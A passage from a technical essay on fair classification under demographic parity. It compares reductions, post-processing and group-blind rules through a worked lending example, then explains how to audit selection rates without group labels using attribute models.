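They address the first problem with a method they call unprocessing. They take a model trained under a fairness constraint and choose a new cut-off for each group to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are. For the second problem, they wrote a version of post-processing that can also allow a chosen level of disparity. They then picked the single model that was most accurate after unprocessing and post-processed it to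 every level of disparity.

In "Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness", Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six data sets, mostly US census surveys with up to 2.3 million records. On each of the five census tasks, they trained 50 versions of each of 20 combinations of learner and fairness method, including both of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions. Exponentiated gradient was one of the two best methods that act during training, but post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat everything else at every level of disparity. Exponentiated gradient also took about ten times as long to fit as an ordinary model.

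This is a strong reason to choose post-processing for a firm that may use group labels for every decision. The reason is weaker for a firm that cannot, because all the post-processing in the study set a separate cut-off for each group. The study tested equalised odds, not demographic parity. The reductions did help on one of the five census tasks, where the most accurate scores came from a model trained by grid search.

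Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's post-processing tool for demographic parity in eight evaluations, in fields including credit, criminal justice and education. The tool reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 5.

Most of the failures at the high end came from how the gap was measured. The COMPAS test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and the reported gap was the largest difference between any two groups. By that measure, post-processing a logistic regression widened the gap from 0.545 to 0.714. Among groups of at least 30 people, post-processing narrowed the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. Very small groups can distort tests of reductions in the same way.

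One of Narla's lending results also shows why a parity figure should be reported with the selection rates. Before the constraint was applied, one model predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. Afterwards the two rates were almost equal, because the predicted default rate had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter. Part of that rise came from a change in what the tool was maximising, and the study did not separate this from the effect of the constraint.

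Two recent studies test exponentiated gradient itself with a parity constraint. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) used simulated loan applications from two groups, in 16 scenarios with different amounts of prejudice and imbalance between the groups. Exponentiated gradient ranked first on fairness in all 16 scenarios when all the data was available at once, and in 15 when the data arrived as a stream. It never ranked first on predictive performance, and in the stream it never beat the unconstrained model. These ranks do not show how much predictive performance was lost. The fairness score includes the parity gap, which favours a method designed to reduce that gap. Automatic reweighting often ranked second on fairness with the full data, but it left a noticeable parity gap.

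Boubekraoui and colleagues ran the original algorithm on three data sets with binary outcomes, using logistic regression as the learner and ten train-test splits of each data set. The parity version had the smallest parity gap, as expected, but on the US census data it produced larger differences in error rates between groups than training with no constraint. They paired accuracy with each of three fairness measures on each data set, which gave nine comparisons. The parity version offered an efficient trade-off in six of them and the equalised-odds version in eight.

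The choice of data weakens these last results. The three data sets were the census records, COMPAS and a German credit file, and Cruz and Hardt deliberately avoided the last two. They cite serious problems in how the COMPAS data were gathered. They also note that the German file has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and that its coding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex, which is the protected attribute Boubekraoui and colleagues used for that file.

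### More outcomes, several constraints and privacy

A lender may want to sort applicants into "approve", "refer to a person" and "refuse", but the original method cannot do this. Boubekraoui and colleagues extend it by requiring every group to receive each outcome at the same rate. Each training example has a weight for each outcome. Their version can also enforce demographic parity and equalised odds together, within a chosen tolerance.

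On seven data sets with three or more outcomes, at least one of their variants beat plain logistic regression on both accuracy and fairness in 90.5% of comparisons. Their method did better than a rival that resamples the training data when both used boosted trees, but worse when both used random forests. One of the seven data sets describes wines and treats the type of wine as the protected attribute, so some of the comparisons check the calculations more than they test any real use.

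Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the ideal rule for any number of outcomes when the classifier cannot see the group. For demographic parity, an applicant with inputs x gets the outcome i with the highest value of

η_i(x) + Σ_a λ_{i,a} (1 − P(a|x)/p_a).

Here η_i(x) is the probability that i is the correct outcome, and each outcome has its own multiplier for each group. The formula compares P(a|x) with p_a, as the two-outcome rule does. Zhang and colleagues use it to build both a reduction and a post-processing method. Post-processing usually needs group labels at decision time, but this method uses an attribute model's estimate of the applicant's group instead.

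Other researchers have added differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one person's record barely alters the probability of any result. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) still calls a learner repeatedly but makes each call private, and calculates how much extra data this requires. Its main aim is to keep the protected attribute private. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) protects the whole record. At each training step, its algorithm counts the predictions for each group, adds random noise to the counts and calculates every constraint violation from the noisy counts. The algorithm outperformed the best earlier private method on four standard benchmarks and handled 18 constraints at once on census data.

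Their method works only with models that train by small gradient steps, so it loses the freedom to use any learner. It must also allow some slack, since exact equality is generally impossible under differential privacy. Neither approach hides group labels from the people training the model, and Alabi assumes a trusted party holds all the data.

### Are randomised decisions arbitrary?

In the lender's final mixture, the random draw affects only the applicants in cell 2, who make up a fifth of the total and each have an even chance of a loan. Two of them can give identical answers on the form and get different decisions, and the lender cannot give the refused applicant a reason for the difference. If the software draws a new number for each application, the refused applicant can get another chance by applying again.

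One reply is that a lottery with known odds differs from an arbitrary decision. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) separates processes that people can analyse with probability theory from those that are only unpredictable, such as software whose results vary slightly with how it schedules its calculations. The lender's draw is of the first kind, and the lender can state the odds, record them for each applicant and check that the software follows them. The draw is also confined to close calls. Zhang and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier needs to randomise only between outcomes that are exactly tied once the parity charges are included.

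That shows the lottery is controlled, which may not satisfy an applicant it rejects. The tie depends on the lender's decision to pursue exact parity. Without a parity penalty, the lender would do better to accept everyone in cell 2, since 60% of them repay.

Post-processing does not necessarily avoid randomised predictions. Cruz and Hardt note that exact equalised odds can require random decisions for all groups but one. Narla found that Fairlearn's post-processing tool gave different predictions on identical runs until he fixed the random seed for the predictions as well as for training.

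Allowing some slack can make randomising unnecessary. With a slack of 0.05, the lender's best classifier is the single rule that accepts cells 1, 2 and 3. Its error is 2 points lower than the mixture's, so a lender that can accept a 10-point gap has little reason to randomise. With a slack of 0.02, the lender would need a mixture again.

A lender who insists on exact parity could replace the random number with a fixed formula based on, for example, the application number. The decision would then be repeatable, and reapplying would not help if the lender reused the original number. But the refused applicant would still have no better explanation for the refusal. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that an earlier method for making randomised classifiers deterministic typically gave similar people very different predictions, and looks for a method that preserves both the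 overall rates and the similar treatment of similar people.

Such a conversion works less well when many people share the same inputs. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) cites a limit that Cotter and colleagues proved, which is stricter when a larger share of people has exactly the same predicted probability. In the lending example, cell 2 alone contains 20% of applicants. If the lender asked for more detail on the form, it could divide cell 2 by something relevant to repayment and accept the stronger applicants, which would at least give the rejected ones a reason for the decision.

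## How a model that cannot see group membership equalises selection rates

A group-blind model treats everyone with the same inputs alike, so it cannot raise one group's selection rate directly. It can only change which inputs it accepts, and the effect on the parity gap depends on how common those inputs are in each group.

### Parity through proxies

For a group-blind rule, the parity gap is a sum over all possible inputs:

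parity gap = Σ_x h(x) · [P(x|a) − P(x|b)].

Here h(x) is the probability that the rule accepts someone with inputs x, and P(x|a) is the share of group a who have those inputs. In the lending example, the difference in brackets is 0.2 for cells 1 and 2, −0.3 for cell 3 and −0.1 for cell 4. So the lender can narrow the gap only by accepting more people from cells 3 and 4, which are more common in group b, or fewer from cells 1 and 2, which are more common in group a. If both groups were spread across the cells identically, every difference would be zero and every rule would satisfy parity.

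The acceptance rule derived earlier from the training costs makes this trade as accurately as possible. With equal groups, it accepts an applicant when

η(x) > ½ + δ(P(a|x) − ½).

The right side is the threshold that the applicant's probability of repayment must exceed, and it rises with P(a|x). The lender reaches parity at δ = 0.4, which gives the following thresholds.

| Cell | Probability of repayment | Share of the cell in group a | Bar | Decision |
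|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Accept half |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | Accept |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.46 | Refuse |

A perfect learner sets these bars without receiving a group label as an input. Training has in effect built a predictor of group membership into the model. Divol and Gaucher prove a similar result for numerical predictions, such as salaries, with two groups. The best group-blind prediction under parity depends only on the outcome expected from a person's inputs and on how strongly those inputs indicate one group or the other. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) covers classifiers that must be fair on several protected attributes at once. For these, the correction to the cut-off is a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group.

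These results are about ideal models. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in neural networks trained on photographs of faces. For each of 72 pairs of a trait to predict and a protected attribute, they trained networks with twelve strengths of parity penalty. They then tested how well a linear model could recover the protected attribute from each network's last internal layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, recovery tended to improve as the penalty grew.

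They also imitated the parity-trained networks by adding a weighted gender score to the score of an ordinary network. In predicting whether a face was labelled "attractive", the imitation matched the original about as well as a second training run did. Replacing each person's gender score with one typical of the other gender changed up to 30% of decisions, whereas retraining with a different random seed changed only about 7%. On another task, where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions depended on the gender score. The networks used a penalty term or relabelled training data rather than reductions, but a reduction also adds a penalty for disparity to the error.

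### Who gains and who loses

The lender's mixture accepts everyone in cell 3, where 40% repay, but only half of those in cell 2, where 60% repay. Within each group, it therefore favours the cell with the lower repayment rate. Compared with the most accurate rule, the 40% of group b in cell 3 gain a loan, while the 10% in cell 2 go from certain approval to a 50% chance. Those in cell 2 are more likely to repay than those who gain. They lose from a measure meant to help their group because most people who give the same answers on the form belong to group a.

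The measure also helps people it was not aimed at, since the one in five applicants in cell 3 who belong to group a get loans too.

Divol and Gaucher prove that this is a general problem. The best numerical predictions under parity keep the members of each group in their original order when the model can see the group, but do not always do so when it cannot. The same paper shows that, surprisingly, in some classification problems the best group-blind classifier under parity refuses a loan applicant when the lender's standards are loose and accepts the same applicant when they are stricter.

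### The advantage of seeing the group

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley argue that a developer who wants equal selection rates should use the group label openly and set a separate cut-off for each group.

The proof starts by fixing the two selection rates. If a lender must accept 65% of a group, it makes the fewest mistakes by accepting the 65% most likely to repay. If it has refused someone with a better chance of repaying than someone it accepted from the same group, swapping the two leaves the selection rate unchanged and reduces the expected error. A separate cut-off for each group leaves no such swaps. A group-blind rule with the same two rates can be as accurate as the separate cut-offs only if it makes the same decisions. The argument also applies to partial parity, whether the developer limits the difference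 between the rates or their ratio.

The lender could reduce its error by swapping who gets loans within each group. In group a, it could take loans from the 10% in cell 3 and give them to people it refused in cell 2. In group b, it could take loans from people in cell 3 and give them to the 5% it refused in cell 2. Both groups would still have a selection rate of 65%, and the error would fall from 33.5% to 30.5%.

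A group-aware rule, which takes the group label as an input, has the same 30.5% error at any common selection rate from 40% to 70%. At 70%, it accepts everyone in cells 1 and 2, but only group b in cell 3.

| Rule | Selection rate, a | Selection rate, b | Error | Lose a loan, a | Lose a loan, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 70% | 30% | 26.5% | – | – |
| Group-blind, exact parity | 65% | 65% | 33.5% | 15% | 5% |
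| Group-aware, exact parity | 70% | 70% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns give the share of each group who would have had a loan under the most accurate rule but lose it. Under the group-aware rule, nobody loses a loan. Group-blind parity adds 7 points to this lender's error, 4 from requiring parity and 3 from preventing the rule from using group membership.

Menon and Williamson show that the overall loss of accuracy from equalising selection rates depends on how closely the probability of the outcome and the probability of group membership are aligned across the inputs.

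The 3 points also depend on the lender knowing every probability exactly. A real developer has to estimate them from data, which adds error. In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, Hou and Zhang (2024) study classifiers that must keep disparity below a limit with a chosen level of confidence, whatever the distribution of the data. They find that group-blind classifiers have an unavoidable extra error, caused by mistakes in predicting the missing group label. If the limit is too strict, this extra error may no longer shrink towards zero, which leaves a classifier with little predictive value. Their main analysis concerns equal selection rates among people with a positive outcome, a criterion related to demographic parity, but their framework also covers other criteria.

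A lender without group labels might try to copy the group-aware rule by guessing each applicant's group. In the example, the best guess is group a for cells 1 and 2 and group b for cells 3 and 4. Applying the group-aware rule to these guesses accepts cells 1, 2 and 3. The gap is still 10 points, because members of group a in cell 3 get loans intended for group b. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues report in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) that this shortcut generally fails for numerical predictions too. In their illustration, it left the unconstrained model's gap in place. Their method uses the probabilities of group membership directly, without assigning anyone to a group.

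### The hiring and admissions experiments

Lipton and colleagues illustrated the harm with simulated hiring data for 2,000 people. In the simulation, past employers hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so employers hired men far more often. Women also had longer hair, which played no part in hiring. The researchers then trained a group-blind classifier on experience and hair length, using a fairness constraint developed by Zafar and colleagues.

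The classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom employers would have hired in the past, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

Removing hair length, which no sensible employer would include anyway, would not have solved the problem, because experience would then have been the only proxy for sex. Without a lottery, the employer could then have equalised the rates only by hiring everyone, hiring no one, or passing over some candidates in favour of others with less experience.

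For a more realistic test, Lipton and colleagues used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. They trained classifiers on half of the records and tested them on the rest. The inputs revealed little about gender, since a model trained to predict it scored only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

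The constraint changed the decisions for 43 students from admission to rejection. Five of these students were women, each of whom resembled the male applicants in her other characteristics. Most of the students whose decisions changed had been close to the cut-off. The harm to women was therefore small and fell on borderline cases, whereas in the simulation, some of the best-qualified women had been rejected.

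Without a constraint, the classifier admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The group-blind constraint could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, which is hardly any better, but they could also reach almost full parity while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

### Does the criticism apply to reductions?

Lipton and colleagues tested only the method of Zafar and colleagues, and that ceiling is a weakness of this method. The method limits the correlation between the group and the classifier's score, which is easier to optimise than the selection rates but only loosely related to them. On census income data, it lowered women's selection rate from 31% of the men's rate to 29%. On credit-card data, it reduced accuracy from 82% to 74% without improving parity. A reduction constrains the selection rates themselves and can mix several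 classifiers, so there is no reason to expect it to have the same ceiling.

The theorem applies to reductions because it holds for any group-blind classifier. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* proves that learning with suitable misclassification costs can yield the most accurate group-blind classifier for any permitted parity gap. Even with a perfect learner, that classifier can still be worse than using separate cut-offs for each group.

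The reordering also carries over, as the lender's mixture shows, but it depends on how much parity the developer requires. With a slack of 0.05, the lender accepts cells 1, 2 and 3, which keeps the cells in order of repayment, and no one in group b loses a loan. The error is 31.5%, compared with 29.5% for the best group-aware rule with the same 10-point gap. All of the harm to group b in this example comes from closing the last 10 points of the gap.

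Developers who accept partial parity can also place the burden on different people depending on how they measure the remaining disparity. Generali Lince and colleagues compare two penalties for numerical predictions, such as interest rates. One produces a gradual compromise across the whole population, while the other enforces parity for only some individuals.

### When separate cut-offs are not available

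Many lenders cannot set separate cut-offs because they have no group labels for their applicants, and others may not be allowed to. US employment law, for instance, expressly prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests, and Lohaus and colleagues argue that some group-blind models may be unlawful for similar reasons. If a lender cannot use the group-aware rule, that rule's lower error is not a reason to reject the group-blind one. The lender's alternatives to the group-blind rule are to accept a larger gap in selection rates or to ask for better information about repayment.

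The harm from hiding group membership from a model also depends on how well the inputs predict it. If they determine it completely, a flexible group-blind model can reproduce separate cut-offs exactly, with no extra error and no reordering within groups. Any group-blind model already satisfies parity if the inputs contain no information about the group. The harm arises between these extremes, where the inputs contain enough information to create a gap in selection rates but not enough to distinguish the group's members from everyone else.

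Face photographs are close to the first extreme, since Lohaus and colleagues could predict gender from them with about 98% accuracy. They compared a model that inferred the protected attribute with separate cut-offs based on the true group label, with both required to remove most of the disparity, and the accuracies were within one percentage point on all eight tasks. A loan form with a few questions about income and address probably reveals much less about group membership.

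Lipton and colleagues point out that this gives developers an awkward incentive to improve a group-blind model by adding inputs that predict the group, even if those inputs have nothing to do with the outcome. If the lender added a question whose answer revealed the group exactly, its error at parity would fall from 33.5% to 30.5%, even if the answer added no information about repayment. Generali Lince and colleagues show that adding a noisy proxy puts the problem somewhere between the blind and aware settings. In either case, the lender's model would still not take the protected attribute as an input, but it could use the added input to infer the group.

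### What the outputs reveal

Under exact parity, the model's decisions are statistically independent of group membership, even though the model relies heavily on clues to it. Learning only that a person was approved or refused therefore gives no information about that person's group.

Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, calculate how much a decision reveals when parity is incomplete. They measure a guess by its balanced accuracy, which is the share of each group guessed correctly, averaged over the two groups. The best guess from one decision has a balanced accuracy of

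½(1 + |parity gap|).

This is 70% for the lender's most accurate rule, 55% for the rule that accepts cells 1, 2 and 3, and 50% (chance level) for the mixture.

The formula applies only to someone who sees the decision and nothing else. Anyone who also knows the applicant's answers on the form can infer what they can about the group from those answers, and the decision adds nothing. A numerical score may reveal more than a decision, because equal selection rates at one cut-off do not guarantee that the two groups have the same distribution of scores. A network's internal layers may reveal even more, as Lohaus and colleagues found.

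Comparing a constrained model's decisions with an unconstrained model's can also reveal group membership, because the decisions that differ are the ones the constraint changed. If we know only that the lender's most accurate rule refuses an applicant, the probability that the applicant belongs to group b is 70%. If the parity mixture accepts the same applicant, they must be in cell 3, and the probability rises to 80%. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found the same pattern in classifiers of face images, using other fairness criteria and training methods. The constrained models' outputs revealed less about sensitive attributes than the unconstrained models' outputs, but the two together revealed more. A firm that replaces an unconstrained model with a constrained one therefore has a privacy reason not to release both sets of decisions.

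## When an audit without group labels gives the exact answer

An auditor of a group-blind model usually has every applicant's inputs and decision but nobody's group. The auditor can still calculate how many members of group a the model accepts, without identifying them, if the share of group a among people with the same inputs is known for each set of inputs. This works because the model treats people with the same inputs alike.

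Those shares come from an attribute model, P(A|X), which the firm can fit to its labelled training file. Training by reductions does not produce this model, so a firm that plans to destroy the group labels after training should fit the attribute model before destroying them.

### The formula and its proof

As before, h(x) is the probability that the classifier accepts someone with inputs x. If decisions depend only on X, the selection rate of group a is

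E[h(X) | A = a] = E[h(X) · P(A = a | X)] / P(A = a).

The proof takes two steps. By definition, the selection rate is the share of all applicants who belong to group a and get accepted, divided by the share who belong to group a:

E[h(X) | A = a] = E[h(X) · 1{A = a}] / P(A = a).

We can take the average in the numerator in two stages, first over people with the same inputs and then over all inputs. Among people with the same inputs, h(X) is fixed, so the first stage only replaces the indicator with its average, P(A = a | X), and the second stage then gives the formula.

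The denominator needs no extra data, because P(A = a) is the average of P(A = a | X) over the live applicants. With n applicants the auditor calculates

Σ h(x_i) · P(a | x_i) / Σ P(a | x_i).

In the weighted estimate, an applicant with a 75% probability of belonging to group a counts as three quarters of a member of group a and one quarter of a member of group b.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed this estimate and worked out when it fails. Write D for the decision and Z for the information the auditor uses to predict the group. In a large sample, the weighted estimate for group a differs from the true rate by

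−E[Cov(1{A = a}, D | Z)] / P(A = a).

The covariance is positive if members of group a get more loans than other people with the same Z, and negative if they get fewer. When Z includes all the model's inputs and the model is deterministic, everyone with the same Z gets the same decision, so the covariance is zero. Chen and colleagues call the condition "trivially satisfied" here. They also tested this on US mortgage records, replacing the real decisions with simulated ones that depended only on the applicant's income band and predicting race from the same band. The weighted estimates matched the true approval rates.

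The audit gives the exact gap for the population the applicants come from, but the gap in any particular set of applicants will differ from it by chance. If the lender in the running example has 1,000 applicants, the gap from a full count with group labels would typically differ from the population's by about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 applicants, the difference would be about 0.3 points.

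The formula is also specific to selection rates. In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) prove that P(A|X) is a perfect substitute for group labels when the aim is demographic parity, whatever the data look like. For error rates, which an audit of equalised odds compares, their proof needs the further assumption that people with the same inputs have the same average outcome in every group. This is true in the lending example, where both groups repay at the same rate within each cell, but a real lender cannot assume it.

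### Auditing the lender

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender, 500 from each group, and the lender uses the randomised classifier that reaches exact parity, with its lottery in cell 2. The auditor knows from the training file what share of each cell belongs to group a.

| Cell | Applicants | Loans | Share in group a | Loans counted for a | Loans counted for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 2/3 | 200 | 100 |
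| 2 | 200 | 100 | 3/4 | 75 | 25 |
| 3 | 250 | 250 | 1/5 | 50 | 200 |
| 4 | 250 | 0 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | | 325 | 325 |

The same weights put 500 applicants in each group, so the estimated selection rates are 65% and 65%, which are the true ones.

Auditors often instead assign each person to a group when the attribute model's probability for that group passes a threshold, then count the assignments as if they were real labels. A threshold of one half puts everyone in cells 1 and 2 in group a and everyone in cells 3 and 4 in group b. This thresholded estimate gives selection rates of 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

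Both audits use the same attribute model, which is correct, so the error comes from the assignment. It moves 150 members of group b into group a, 125 of whom have loans, and 150 members of group a into group b, 50 of whom have loans. The group sizes stay the same, but group a's loan count is 75 too high and group b's is 75 too low.

The auditor could use a stricter threshold, such as 0.7, to leave out doubtful cases. They would then classify only cells 2 and 3 and drop the other 55% of applicants. The table compares the methods on four of the lender's possible rules, with gaps in percentage points.

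| Cells accepted | True gap | Weighted estimate | Thresholded at 0.5 | Thresholded at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 1, half of 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 | −50 |
| 1, 3 | −10 | −10 | 10 | −100 |

The thresholded estimate is wrong in every row, sometimes even in sign, and no single adjustment would correct every row. Chen and colleagues give a two-neighbourhood example with the same result as the first row, a true gap of 40 points and an estimate of 100. They also show that the size of the error depends heavily on the threshold, which an auditor without labels has no way to choose well.

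A developer who trains against assigned groups has the same problem. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that equal selection rates across people's most likely groups do not in general imply equal rates across their true groups. They think the result may be folklore, but they could not find a published proof.

### Randomised decisions

The weighted calculation relied on the lottery in cell 2 giving both groups the same chance, which the auditor may not know. Suppose the lender's records show only who got a loan. Cell 2 contains 150 members of group a and 50 members of group b, and 100 of these people have loans. If all 100 belong to group a, group a's selection rate is 70% and group b's is 60%. If instead all 50 members of group b have loans, along with 50 members of group a, group a's rate is 60% and group b's is 70%. The records are consistent with both cases and with any split in between,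 so the parity gap could lie anywhere from −0.1 to +0.1.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, work out this range in general. Their auditor has two files that cannot be joined person by person. One contains decisions and the other contains group labels, and both contain the variables Z. Among people with the same Z, suppose a share s gets loans and a share p belongs to group a. The share who both belong to group a and have a loan must then lie between

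max(0, s + p − 1) and min(s, p).

For cell 2, where s is 0.5 and p is 0.75, the limits are 0.25 and 0.5. Adding up the limits over all values of Z gives the identified set, which contains every value of the gap consistent with the two files. More data of the same kind will not shrink this set.

Kallus and colleagues prove that the set shrinks to a single value if, for every Z, either the decision or the group is certain. A deterministic group-blind classifier meets this condition when Z includes all its inputs, because s is then always 0 or 1. They also prove the converse, that the data alone cannot determine the gap if both the decision and the group are uncertain for some share of applicants. In the example, this is true only of cell 2.

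Even when Z does not identify group with certainty, the gap has only one possible value if decisions are independent of group among people with the same Z. Kallus and colleagues warn that this assumption is often unrealistic, since the Z that auditors usually have, such as a surname and an address, leaves out much of what connects decisions to groups. But if software uses a lottery, the auditor can read the code and see that the random number does not depend on the applicant.

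The lender can also avoid the question by logging h(x), the probability of acceptance, next to each decision. The auditor then uses 0.5 for everyone in cell 2 and ignores who was accepted. If the lender didn't log h(x), anyone who has the fitted model and an applicant's inputs can usually recalculate it, because Fairlearn stores the component classifiers and their probabilities in the model.

The logged probabilities give the lottery's expected rates, and the actual rates vary around them. With 1,000 applicants, the draw in cell 2 alone typically moves the gap by about 1.4 points either way.

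A lottery that looks neutral may not be. If the lender replaces the random number with a formula based on the application number, that number becomes in effect another input. When branches hand out application numbers in blocks, the draw then depends on the branch and so perhaps on the group. Repeat applications can also create a gap between groups. If members of group a apply a second time after losing the draw and members of group b do not, three quarters of group a's members in cell 2 end up with a loan. The overall share of people with loans is then 72.5% in group a and 65% in group b, even though the log correctly records an even chance for each application.

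### How good the attribute model must be

No real attribute model is perfect, and an audit does not need a perfect one. Let p̂(x) be the estimated probability that someone with inputs x belongs to group a. The weighted estimate is exact if

E[1{A = a} − p̂(X)] = 0 and E[h(X) · (1{A = a} − p̂(X))] = 0.

The two equations require the errors to average to zero over all applicants, and also when each applicant is weighted by their probability of acceptance. The first equation makes the estimate's denominator correct, and the second its numerator. With two groups, the same equations also make the estimate for group b exact.

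These conditions are weak enough that an inaccurate attribute model can meet them. Suppose an auditor of the lender merges cells 1 and 3, because the lender accepts everyone in both. Of the 550 people in them, 250 belong to group a, so the auditor gives each person a 45% probability of belonging to it. That is far from the true shares, which are 67% in cell 1 and 20% in cell 3. If the auditor used these probabilities to guess people's groups, 60% of the guesses would be right, compared with 70% for the correct attribute model. The estimated selection rates are still 65% for both groups, because the errors in the two cells cancel out.

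Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, also found in US census data that a model that guesses groups more accurately does not always measure gaps more accurately. They trained seven models to predict people's sex and used the predictions to measure how an income classifier treated men and women. The true gap was −0.115. The least accurate model, a logistic regression on three variables, predicted sex correctly 82.7% of the time and gave the best estimate, −0.120. A support vector machine that was correct 83.8% of the time gave the worst, −0.205. The study assigned each person to a group and compared selection rates only among people with high incomes, so it does not test the weighted estimate of the parity gap. It does show that a vendor's accuracy figure for an attribute model is weak evidence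 of whether an audit can rely on the model.

The average error among accepted applicants matters much more. Half of the lender's borrowers belong to group a. If an attribute model put that share at 48%, the 2-point error would produce selection rates of 62.4% and 67.6%, a false gap of about 5 points. The problem grows if one group is small, because the auditor divides by its share of applicants. If group b made up 10% of applicants and the lender accepted 65% of each group, the same error would produce a false gap of over 14 points. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, find the same pattern for a related estimate, where the tolerable error shrinks as the group gets smaller and as the acceptance rate rises.

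In an audit of a lender that claims parity, an estimated gap near zero is not evidence that the attribute model works. An attribute model that gives everyone a 50% probability produces an estimate of zero for every lender. That estimate is correct for this lender, but for the most accurate rule it would miss the entire 40-point gap. An attribute model that has learned little from the inputs tends to err in the same direction, towards a finding of parity.

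### Multiaccuracy

A predictor is multiaccurate for a collection of sets of people if its errors average to zero on every set in the collection. An audit of one deterministic classifier needs a predictor that is multiaccurate for only two sets, all applicants and the applicants the classifier accepts.

Diana and colleagues wanted one party with access to group labels to build an attribute model that other developers, who have no labels, could use to train fair classifiers. Such a model has to be multiaccurate for the accepted applicants of every classifier those developers might choose. The search for one resembles the reduction, in that one player adjusts the attribute model while the other calls a cost-sensitive learner to find the classifier on which the model's errors are worst.

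Diana and colleagues trained classifiers to predict six outcomes from New York State census survey data, with sex, age and race as protected attributes. They used the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues with estimated group membership in place of the true group labels, and the constraint was equal error rates rather than demographic parity. The estimates often worked almost as well as the true labels. They failed on some tasks, but each time the researchers could see the failure while training the model that estimated group membership.

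### A logistic model that meets the conditions

An auditor of a single classifier can meet both conditions with ordinary software by fitting a logistic regression that predicts group membership from the inputs and h(x), the classifier's acceptance probability.

This works because of how logistic regression chooses its coefficients. It maximises the likelihood of the observed labels, and at the maximum the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero. For feature j, with value f_ij for person i, that means

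Σ_i f_ij · (1{A_i = a} − p̂(x_i)) = 0.

The constant term is a feature that equals 1 for everyone, so its equation sets the sum of the errors to zero. The equation for h sets the sum of the errors, weighted by the probability of acceptance, to zero. These are the two conditions above, and they hold on the fitting sample even if the logistic form is quite wrong.

*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) proves and uses the same property for ordinary least squares, where the errors are uncorrelated with every feature in the regression. Software often adds a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the equations hold only approximately. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows that with a penalty of α times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, each average error can be as large as α. With two groups of equal size and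 no penalty on the constant, an α of 0.005 could distort the parity gap by up to 2 percentage points.

A firm that already has a more elaborate attribute model can keep it and feed its output, together with h(x), into a final logistic regression. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues did something similar with mortgage applications from five US states. Using labelled data, they fitted a new model that combined race probabilities based on census tracts with the lender's decision, the applicant's income and the loan amount. For all four racial groups they studied, the new model estimated approval rates more accurately than the census probabilities alone.

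Meeting the conditions on the fitting sample proves very little, however, because on that sample the weighted estimate is algebraically identical to a direct count of the labels. If the sample is also the classifier's training file, the reduction has already forced its selection rates to be equal across groups. The estimate will then show equal rates whether or not the classifier treats new applicants equally.

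The auditor therefore has to check both averages on people whose labels were not used to fit either model. Diana and colleagues prove that an attribute model that does well on a large enough sample will also do well in the population, but the required size grows with the complexity of both the attribute model and the classifiers. The check also takes many labels. With 10,000 fresh ones, the estimate of the lender's gap has a margin of about 1.6 points either way from sampling error alone. A held-out part of the training file is enough to detect overfitting, but the auditor needs labels from current applicants to detect that an attribute model has gone out of date.

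A direct count from the labelled file describes only the people in that file. A firm needs an attribute model to apply the file's information to its current applicants, who may be a different mix. For this purpose, the model should use the full inputs along with h(x). A model based on h(x) alone cannot distinguish cell 1 from cell 3, and its errors stop cancelling when the proportions of applicants from those two cells change.

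### What breaks the result

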